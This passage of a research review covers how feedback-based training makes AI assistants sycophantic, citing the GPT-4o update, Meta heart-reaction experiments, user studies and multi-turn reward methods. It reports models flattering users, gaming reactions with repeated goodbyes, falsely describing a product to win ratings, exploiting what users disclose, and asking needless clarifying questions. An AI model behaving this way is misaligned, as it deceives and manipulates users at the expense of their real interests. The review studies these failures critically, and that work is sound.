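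Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate replies to their own messages, because someone who has a misconception will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. They haven't tested this, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are collected this way. They propose subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing replies to keep agreement as common as it was before training. The developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. A similar penalty for bare answers would be harder to apply, since a bare answer is sometimes what the student's goal requires.

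### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

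OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weights given to them affect the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

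This could happen even if no signal starts to favor sycophancy or scores a reply differently than before. As a made-up example, suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above an agreeing reply, while the thumbs signal scores it two points below. If thumbs make up 10% of the total weight, the correction leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. At 40%, it trails by 0.2 points, and training favors the agreeing reply.

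OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a live trial, a small group of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the signals from users were positive. Live trials record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at pleasing people in the moment.

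In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a later post, it reported that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Neither statement specifies how much the thumbs signal contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, and it hasn't published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal. The episode is therefore better evidence that tests of what users like can miss sycophancy than it is that training on thumbs ratings causes it.

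### What a thumbs-up records

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct experiment from Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart, called a Love Reaction, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of the assistant, with the same weights on helpfulness and safety, and compared them in live use.

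| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The assistant's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the assistant began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This probably happened because users often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the last message got the credit for everything before it. The reward model learned to predict hearts for goodbyes, so training rewarded the assistant for saying goodbye.

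A second Meta team reached a more negative conclusion. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs, hearts and whether the user would continue within ten minutes. They decided that these models were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

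| What happens in the data | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|
| Users often skip early clarifying replies and give a thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer. | To prefer long answers to clarifying questions |
| Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and good wishes are common. | To reward flattery |
| The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between tasks, such as romantic role-play and making images. | To recognise the task instead of judging the reply |
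| Users' satisfaction in earlier turns helps to predict their reaction. | To judge the earlier turns instead of the latest reply |

The first bias works against belief tracking. Even when a clarifying question is worth asking, users would probably give any thumbs-up to the reply that follows it. The question would enter the data without a thumbs-up, and an assistant trained on that data would learn to guess what the user wants instead of asking.

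The last two biases matter less when a developer compares replies to the same message, because their effect largely cancels out. They can still do harm if a reply can change the task. For example, if romantic role-play gets more thumbs-up, an assistant could raise its score by steering an ordinary chat towards romance.

Nie and colleagues rejected these signals because they were unreliable for increasing engagement, not out of concern for users' lasting goals. But they report no measurements of the four biases and no version trained directly on thumbs. They also cite the failure of their twelfth version. It scored unusually well with a reward model built from user conversations, winning 70.7% of comparisons with the previous version, but a measure of how much people used it fell by 2.9%. Their main reward models learned from trained annotators' choices, so this failure shows the danger of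 optimising too hard against any reward model.

The team kept two of the signals, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, to help choose which replies to train on. They generate several replies to a message, rank them using the main reward model and scores for these two signals, and train the assistant to imitate the best. A biased score can still affect which reply ranks highest, but the assistant isn't directly rewarded for finding new ways to raise that score.

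Some drift has causes other than the ratings. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, the assistant's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the assistant copying the style of earlier turns, so a developer who fixes only the ratings may not remove a habit.

### Liking a reply and living with it

None of this shows that agreeable replies leave people worse off. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested whether they do, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot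 for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after the sycophantic replies.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
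| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A reward model trained on the quality ratings would favour the replies that made people less willing to repair their relationships. Some participants in the second experiment were also told that a person had written the reply. They rated it more highly, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute no more than the same reply did when it was labelled as AI-written.

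The comparison probably overstates the effect of sycophancy. In the live chats, one version of the chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Without a neutral version, the experiment can't separate the effect of praise from that of criticism. Nobody established who had been right in the real conflicts, and the critical chatbot would have misled a participant who had behaved well. All the outcomes were answers participants gave straight after reading or chatting, so they measure intentions rather than later behaviour.

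*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed some of these problems in five studies with 3,075 people. Its neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second program removed any remaining validating language. In one study, 500 people each discussed a personal problem briefly with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. If the rest had split evenly between the other two, a Bradley-Terry model would put it about 0.88 points ahead of each, close to the bare answer's lead with the student. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave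 the most useful advice.

Other studies found drawbacks. In a comparison involving 592 people, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood by a friend, partner or relative than those who talked to the neutral one (d = 0.18, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

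The longest study assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, mostly about actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 vs. 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20). They also preferred advice from friends and family over the chatbot's less strongly, by 0.37 points (d = 0.19). The two groups did not detectably differ in how much time they spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or their intellectual humility.

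These effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. In a further study of 1,099 people, users blamed the other person no more after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot, so criticism may well account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found. The people who chose a chatbot were not the ones followed for three weeks, so it is unknown whether those who most prefer sycophancy are harmed the most.

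The most important result for reward models is that the ratings never came to reflect the sycophantic chatbot's harm. Throughout the three weeks, participants felt better after talking to it than to the neutral chatbot and rated its conversations as more helpful. Collecting twelve ratings from each person instead of one would have made a developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that the sycophantic chatbot was better for users.

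Real users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that they could distort users' beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against their own values. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The researchers also acknowledge that some users may really want to defer to an assistant.

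### Where turn ratings work

Ratings of single turns became standard because they work well for many requests. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training assistants on long-term well-being, but accept that immediate preferences are a good guide when people can judge success at once. A programmer can see whether the code runs, and a traveller can see whether the reply gives the platform number they need.

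Such ratings are also cheap because users give them without being paid. At one heart per thousand messages, ten million messages yield about 10,000 reactions. A reward model can average out much of the noise in single judgements, but not a bias that raters share. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies, then trained one reward model only on unanimous judgements and another on one randomly chosen judgement per pair. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, both models were right about 71% of the time.

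A turn rating also points to a particular reply. If a student fails an exam in June, the cause could be any of several hundred replies, or something outside the conversations. A thumbs-down in March identifies one reply to examine, and OpenAI still says a thumbs-down is usually a sign that something went wrong. A developer needs to check what went wrong, because Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised an assistant for correctly refusing a request.

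Reactions also help developers check a model before release. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant that had not been trained to get more hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how many hearts users gave. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week, though return visits are weak evidence of benefit, as the model of impulsive use showed. The score is likely to predict hearts less reliably once developers train on it, since an assistant can then raise it by saying goodbye.

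Most conversations probably give ratings little chance to mislead. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe risk they measured, in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Milder conflicts like the student's must be more common. Both kinds are concentrated in particular uses, and Sharma and colleagues found the highest risk in areas such as relationships and health. A developer could therefore give thumbs ratings more weight for code that the user has just run, and very little for advice about an argument with a partner, where the result may not be known for weeks. For such advice, the developer could use later judgements, known as hindsight feedback.

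## Rewarding whole conversations and later outcomes

Judging a reply later can reverse its ranking. Suppose a quick answer to the statistics exercise scores 0.9 when the student rates it that night and 0.3 after the exam. Guided help, meaning a hint followed by a check of the student's own attempt, scores 0.6 and 0.8. A developer can add the later score to the immediate one, multiplied by a weight *w*:

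total = score now + w × score later

| w | Quick answer | Guided help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

Guided help scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.6. With a weighted average, (1 − w) × now + w × later, the threshold would be 0.375, so a weight is hard to interpret without its formula.

Thumbs ratings give only the immediate score. To get the later score, developers can simulate what happens after a reply, ask users to rate it again once they know the consequences, or have raters compare whole conversations.

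### Comparing whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, argue for judging whole conversations instead of single turns. A rater sees two finished conversations with the same starting point and picks the better one. Raters find it hard to judge a reply mid-conversation because its value depends on what follows. If a chatbot doesn't know enough to answer well, a question may be the better reply, but a rater can't tell without seeing how the user responds and how the chatbot uses the answer.

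Training still has to favour one reply over another at each turn. Shani and colleagues therefore value a reply by the conversations it leads to:

Q(conversation so far, reply) = chance that the finished conversation beats one by a comparison assistant − penalty for straying from the original model

The comparison assistant starts from the beginning, so its conversation may be completely different. If hints at turn nine lead to conversations that win 65% of these comparisons, and bare answers lead to ones that win 40%, training makes hints more likely, even if raters who saw only the two replies would have picked the bare answer. The algorithm uses the assistant's current version for comparison and repeats the process. In theory, ignoring the penalty, it approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, an assistant that no alternative would beat more than half the time.

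To test this, the researchers simulated lessons in which the teacher doesn't know in advance how the student learns best, such as through discussion. Google's Gemini Ultra model judged the lessons. The table shows how often teachers trained on whole lessons beat a teacher trained on single replies.

| Size of the teacher model | Reward model for whole lessons | Direct comparison of whole lessons |
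|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 55% | 72% |
| 3 billion parameters | 82% | at least 93% |

The judge rating replies for the single-reply teacher was told to consider how each reply would affect the whole conversation. Telling raters to think ahead may therefore be a poor substitute for showing them what happened. But Gemini Ultra supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, so the teachers trained on whole lessons had been trained on the same kind of judgment used to evaluate them. The judge also looked for clear, enthusiastic teaching and active participation, and nobody tested what the simulated students had learned.

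*INTERMT*, a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, includes human judgements of both single turns and whole conversations. Raters scored each turn on four qualities, such as whether it fitted the context, and then each conversation on five, such as whether it was complete and included the crucial steps. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict each kind of judgement from the other. This worked in both directions, but predicting conversation judgements from turn judgements was consistently harder, which they attributed to turn-level preferences depending on context. They also noticed that a conversation could miss key steps even when its individual replies scored well.

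In the same dataset, the five models tested as judges agreed with people on only 51% to 55% of pairs of whole conversations, when guessing would give 50%. They did no better on single turns. These models were from 2024 and 2025 and were judging images as well as text, so newer ones may do better on text-only conversations. Still, a developer who wants to replace people with a model as the judge of whole conversations should first check that the model agrees with people.

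A whole conversation is also only one session, so tiredness can affect a student's rating of the evening as much as a rating of turn nine. The evening's rating can reflect the harm from a reply that wasted the next five turns, but not from one that seemed fine all evening and later hurt the student's exam performance.

### Turning an outcome into a score for each reply

Comparing conversations in pairs takes a lot of reading. Many services already record a single outcome instead, such as whether a support problem was solved. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, convert such outcomes into a reward model for single replies. The conversion relies on a *Q-function*, which predicts the total reward still to come if the assistant gives a certain reply now and then carries on as usual:

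Q(conversation so far, reply) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here *r₀* is the reward that follows the reply directly, *r₁* the reward one turn later, and γ a discount between 0 and 1. The method, from Meta, has five steps:

1. The developer deploys the assistant and logs complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. For every reply in the logs, the developer adds up the discounted rewards that followed it.
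3. A reward model learns to predict that total from the conversation so far and the reply.
4. Ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give replies that score higher.
5. The developer deploys the new assistant and starts again.

Steps 3 and 4 don't require new software or a simulated user, because the reward model's score already accounts for the rest of the conversation. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new assistant's replies have at least as high a Q-value as the old assistant's, on average, at every point in a conversation, then the new assistant does at least as well over whole conversations. By assumption, an assistant that replies the new way for one turn and the old way afterwards does no worse than the old assistant. Replying the new way for a second turn can't make it worse either, and the same argument applies to each later turn.

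The proof assumes that the Q-function is accurate, which depends on the logs. If the assistant nearly always explains, the logs contain hardly any evidence about what happens after it gives bare answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest deliberately varying features such as tone and length, although the developer then needs a more complicated calculation to correct for the variation. Variation also makes it easier to compare responses. If the assistant sometimes gives a hint and sometimes an answer at the same point in similar conversations, the difference in outcomes isn't due to some students being keener than others.

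The discount factor γ has to be chosen as carefully as *w* in the opening example. Jiang and colleagues set γ at 0.9 per turn, so an outcome four turns away has a weight of 0.66 and one five turns away has a weight of 0.59. Guided help then scores higher than the quick answer if the later score arrives within four turns, but lower if it takes five. After fifty turns the weight is about 0.005, so a developer who cares about the exam has to set γ very close to 1 or apply the discount per session instead of per turn.

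In the experiments, one language model negotiated with another in six settings, such as selling second-hand goods or agreeing on job terms. The scores below are discounted, so a quick deal scores higher than an equally good slow one. The single-turn version leaves out everything after the current turn.

| Setting | Before training | Single-turn version | With Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hand sale | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
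| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project with a partner | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Averaged over the six, the single-turn version achieved about three fifths of the improvement. Looking ahead mattered most where the parties had several things to trade. On camping supplies, a method that learned from which conversations ended in agreement did best, with 0.54. All of these conversations ended with a clear score, but if a developer had to wait until June for exam results, each round of training would take months, and by then the assistant's other replies would have changed too.

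### Dividing the credit between turns

An exam result is one number for a term's worth of replies. If guided help raised a student's chance of passing from 30% to 80%, a trial with about a dozen students in each group would probably detect it. If one reply among hundreds raised the chance from 50% to 52%, the trial would need about 9,800 students in each group. (Both figures assume the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting the effect.)

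A common way of training assistants is to sample several conversations for the same task and reward those that do better than the group's average. When all of them succeed or all of them fail, the comparison provides no information. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened in 39% of groups for a smaller model and 31% for a larger one.

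Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, infer how much each turn contributed. They train a copy of a language model so that, when it finds the replies in a conversation more likely than the original does, the conversation tends to have succeeded. Each turn's score, *R*, measures how much more likely the copy finds that turn's reply. One version of the method then divides the outcome in proportion:

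share of turn k = exp(R_k / η) / sum of exp(R_j / η) over all turns

With η = 1 and scores of 2, 1 and 0, three turns receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the credit. A very large η splits the credit equally among the turns, and a very small one gives it all to the highest-scoring turn. In one tutoring conversation from the paper, the first reply received the most credit from early in training, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the value of resolving an ambiguity early. Thumbs ratings, by contrast, tend to undervalue clarifying questions.

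Wang and colleagues report that this beat several other ways of sharing credit, including equal shares and a language model's rating of each turn. But the shares come from patterns in successful conversations, so they don't show what would have happened if the assistant had replied differently. The "tutoring" outcome also depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the student could solve the next problem alone. The simulated student reveals a maths problem bit by bit, so a tutor could score full marks by collecting the missing details and giving the correct answer without explanation.

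### The user's next message as evidence

Zhao and colleagues use something that every conversation already contains, the user's next message. They classify it by what the user does:

| User's next move | Score for what the assistant just did |
|---|---|
| Confirms, finishes, or supplies information the assistant asked for | +1 |
| Is vague | 0 |
| Asks for clarification, challenges the solution, or changes their mind | −1 |

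They compare this score with the scores at the same point in other conversations about the same task, and add half of the result to the credit for the final outcome. A clarifying question that gets a useful reply therefore earns credit immediately, while a confusing instruction loses credit even if the assistant recovers later.

On nine sets of simulated customer-service tasks, this raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one. Most of the gain came from two sets of telecoms tasks, without which the averages rise by only 2.7 and 0.4 points. In the telecoms tasks, users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message often shows whether the last instruction worked. As with thumbs ratings, a reaction is most useful when the user can already see the result.

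The timing and content of the reactions both mattered. In a single run with the smaller model, the method averaged 39.4%, compared with 34.7% for final outcomes alone. The average fell to 33.9% when the researchers attached each reaction to the wrong turn, and to 32.7% when they randomised the reactions.

A tutor trained this way could repeat the mistakes of turn ratings. If the student gets a bare answer and writes "thanks, next one", the answer earns +1. If the student responds to an explanation with "actually, just give me the answer", the explanation loses a point, though the student may have changed their mind because it was late. Zhao and colleagues note that a change of mind may have nothing to do with the assistant, and they limit the weight on reactions so that the verified outcome usually outweighs them. A developer without a reliable outcome couldn't rely on this safeguard. Zhao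 and colleagues' simulated users also labelled their own moves, whereas a developer would have to infer a real user's intention from the wording of the message.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A developer who can't wait for outcomes can simulate them. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by having a language model play the user for a few more turns and judging where the conversation ends up. They call the score the *multiturn-aware reward*:

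reward(reply) = average, over simulated continuations, of R(whole conversation, user's goal)

R = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final result with a reference solution. Tokens are the pieces of words that the user must read and write, and λ sets their weight. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and computation.

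In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also removes common words, which the user didn't request, while another asks about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the first was wrong and the second had no code yet. When the scoring included two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher because it led to a correct program.

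Training on this reward improved a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on all three of the researchers' tasks. On 200 mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions, a difference of eight correct answers. The largest gains were in interactivity, but these are less informative because the training reward included a language model's rating of interactivity. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. However, it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%, so some of its additional clarifying questions were unnecessary.

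The researchers then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. Each person had at least eight turns and rated the result from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Trained assistant compared with the original model |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 17.6% higher |
| Time spent | 10.4% less |
| Share who rated their document 9 to 10 | 56.9%, compared with 39.3% |

Ratings of the original model fell in the later turns, and one user complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Ratings of the trained assistant rose, although one person disliked having to repeat information. These are good results for an assistant trained only on simulated users. But people rated their own documents as soon as they finished, so we can't tell from the study whether a personal statement helped anyone get a place on a course.

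The developer also has to give the simulated user a goal. The next table applies the formula to the student, using invented values. Interactivity is 0.5 for both replies, and the length penalty is 0.04 for the quick answer and 0.30 for guided help.

| Goal given to the simulated student | Quick answer | Guided help |
|---|---|---|
| Finish this exercise | 1 − 0.04 + 0.5 = 1.46 | 1 − 0.30 + 0.5 = 1.20 |
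| Solve a similar exercise alone | 0.3 − 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.76 | 0.8 − 0.30 + 0.5 = 1.00 |

The simulated student's goal determines which reply scores higher, so the simulation can show what would follow if the student wanted to learn, but not whether the student does. A developer could simulate the student with each goal and weight the scores by the probability the assistant assigns to that goal. The simulated student would still have to act like a real one, and the simulators that Mehri and colleagues tested often strayed from their goals.

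### Asking after the consequences

A simulated conversation still ends before the user acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, also simulate what happens next, and collect feedback only afterwards. They distinguish two estimates of how useful a conversation was:

- The *foresight value* is the benefit that the user expects, given what they believe at the end of the conversation.
- The *hindsight value* is the benefit expected by a separate model of the world, which predicts the consequences without relying on what the assistant told the user.

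An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic. Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and the assistant falsely says that one in the shop is 8K. The shopper expects to be happy with it and rates the conversation highly, but the television won't meet the shopper's need. Feedback on the simulated purchase removes this incentive to mislead. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the model of the world makes mistakes, since what the assistant says can't influence those mistakes. The mistakes still matter, because training would favour whatever the model wrongly predicts will turn out well.

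They tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, the assistant could see the price and features of three options, while the simulated user had to ask about them. The *true utility* was −1 if the user's choice didn't meet their requirement and 0 if they chose nothing. For a suitable choice, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying 1,000 dollars when 800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

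Ordinary training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction in all three settings but lowered true utility. In the shopping setting, utility fell below zero, so the average simulated customer would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and utility. A language model played the users and gave the feedback, so these results show what training does if people rate the way that model did.

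The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, in the shopping setting only. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the two assistants, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
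|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer either assistant. Immediate ratings tracked true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant but not among those who used the other, so these ratings may be more trustworthy once an assistant is honest.

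Participants in the study could judge the product in hindsight unusually easily, because they had one clear requirement and learned at once whether the product met it. Real consequences can be much harder to notice. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users' ratings of the sycophantic chatbot never came to reflect its harm, presumably because nothing helped them connect the chatbot to their lower satisfaction with their social lives. Similarly, a student who fails an exam in June might blame the exam or their own laziness before blaming the bare answers they got from a chatbot in March. Developers should therefore tell raters what a reply led to, as well as asking them to rate it later.

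Ratings that users give after seeing real outcomes also reward lucky advice. A student who skips half the syllabus on an assistant's advice will rate that advice highly if the exam happens to cover only the other half. In a simulation, the developer can reduce the effect of luck by running the exam many times and averaging the results. But predicting an exam is much harder than checking whether a television is 8K, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of events would need more elaborate simulations.

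### Choosing the outcome

All these methods train an assistant towards whatever outcome the developer records, and companies mostly record outcomes that matter to them. Jiang and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the number of purchases while an assistant is in use. An earlier version of their paper, *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, tested the method on conversations modelled on those between sales agents and customers. In the second-hand sale, the assistant plays the seller, and its reward is the sale price as a share of the listing price, so a higher score should not be counted as a benefit to the buyer.

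The behaviour that emerged in two of the negotiations is also a reason for caution. Without being instructed to, the trained assistants revealed their own private values less often and made more use of what the other side had disclosed. This is sensible in bargaining, but if a tutoring company used subscription renewals as its outcome, similar training could teach an assistant to use what students disclose to keep them subscribed. A student who could no longer work without the assistant would count as a success. A Q-function would be better than thumbs ratings at finding replies that create this dependence, because it estimates their effect on later outcomes.

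Rewarding an outcome can encourage the wrong behavior even when the developer chose that outcome for the user's sake. If the developer asks students how satisfied they are with their exam results, an assistant could raise their ratings by persuading them to expect less. A later section discusses this problem.

For the student in the example, the result of a short unaided exercise at the start of the next session would be a better outcome to reward than renewals or satisfaction. It measures what the student said they wanted, and it can be collected for every session, within days instead of months. The student also does the exercise in a different mood from the night before. This would be the wrong outcome for a student who needs one number for a report and never plans to study statistics, so the developer has to know the user's goal before deciding what counts as success.

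## Reward models that take the user and the situation as inputs

Whether a quick answer succeeds depends on the user's goal, which a reward model can account for only if its input contains some sign of it. Suppose 70% of the labels in a dataset come from hurried users, who prefer short replies 90% of the time, and 30% come from studying users, who prefer them 10% of the time. If nothing in the prompts separates the two groups, short replies win 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting reward model scores them 0.66 points higher (in log-odds) for everyone. A model fitted to each group separately would score them 2.2 points higher for hurried users and 2.2 points lower for studying users.

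Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the 0.66 more precise. The two groups may also contain the same people, since a student can be studying in the afternoon and in a hurry at midnight.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this problem *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or the day of the week. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of replies compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by *Borda count*, the average probability that a reply beats another reply. This reflects how often people prefer a reply but not how much they gain from it.

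Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. To use made-up numbers, suppose that when a reply mentions the grant, 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit and the other 20% each gain 20 units. The average user gains 3.2 units, but 80% of raters pick the reply without the grant, so the reward model favours that reply. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, the average user would lose 0.4 units, but raters who always pick what suits them better would make the same picks. They prove that no method can always rank replies by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. The reward model's ranking does match the ranking by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random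 variation to every reply.

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. In one version, the reward model returns a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. A wide distribution is a sign to the developer that people disagree about a reply for reasons the input doesn't contain.

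To test this, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters judged which reply was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. In models trained on only one kind of judgement, the visible text accounted for 89% and 77% of the variance in scores. When the two kinds were combined without labels to tell them apart, it accounted for 53%. They then ranked replies by the bottom 1% of each reply's score distribution, which penalises any reply that some raters would strongly dislike. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into harmful behaviour, a standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. The best model using the bottom 1% preferred it 13% of the time, but was two percentage points less accurate than the standard model at judging helpfulness.

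For the student, a cautious ranking would probably favour the reply that gives the number with two lines of working, which neither group much dislikes. That is a sensible fallback when an assistant knows nothing about the user. But a wide distribution doesn't show which group the student belongs to tonight, and inconsistent ratings can widen it as much as real differences in what people want.

### Inferring the user from other choices

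Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer the missing information from a person's other choices. Their method trains two components together:

1. An encoder reads a few comparisons labelled by one person. It returns a probability distribution over a list of numbers, *z*, which represents whatever sets that person's preferences apart.
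2. A reward model reads a reply along with a value of *z* drawn from that distribution, and returns a score.

Training adjusts both so that the scores predict the same person's picks, and it penalizes moving *z* far from a distribution shared by everyone. Nobody has to label users as hurried or studying, but the developer must record which comparisons came from the same person.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, each of whom picked replies according to a single quality. With one user who cared about helpfulness and another who cared about honesty, the method correctly predicted 75% of their choices, while a standard reward model predicted 50%. With four such users, the figures were 61% and 53%. These gaps are probably larger than a developer would see in practice, because the researchers removed pairs on which all the users agreed. The method still did better than a standard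 reward model when a quarter of the answers it used to infer *z* were wrong.

Poddar and colleagues point out that the extra data is easy to collect when raters answer questions in batches. A batch usually comes from one sitting, though, so *z* would combine the rater's lasting preferences with that day's mood. A developer could test for this by inferring *z* from one session and using it to predict the same rater's choices in another. The test wouldn't work with simulated users whose preferences are fixed, because they have no moods.

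### Describing the situation

Users can also describe their situation in words. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the reward model's job into identifying the context and then scoring replies for that context. They show that the total error has a limit:

error ≤ scoring error in the true context + change in the predicted score from guessing the wrong context

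Suppose an explanation's true lead is 2.2 points for a studying user, and the reward model predicts 1.8 for studying users and −2.0 for hurried ones. If the model misclassifies this user as hurried, its prediction is off by 4.2 points, of which 0.4 comes from scoring and 3.8 from the misclassification. In a case like this, paying raters to record the context would help more than paying for more comparisons.

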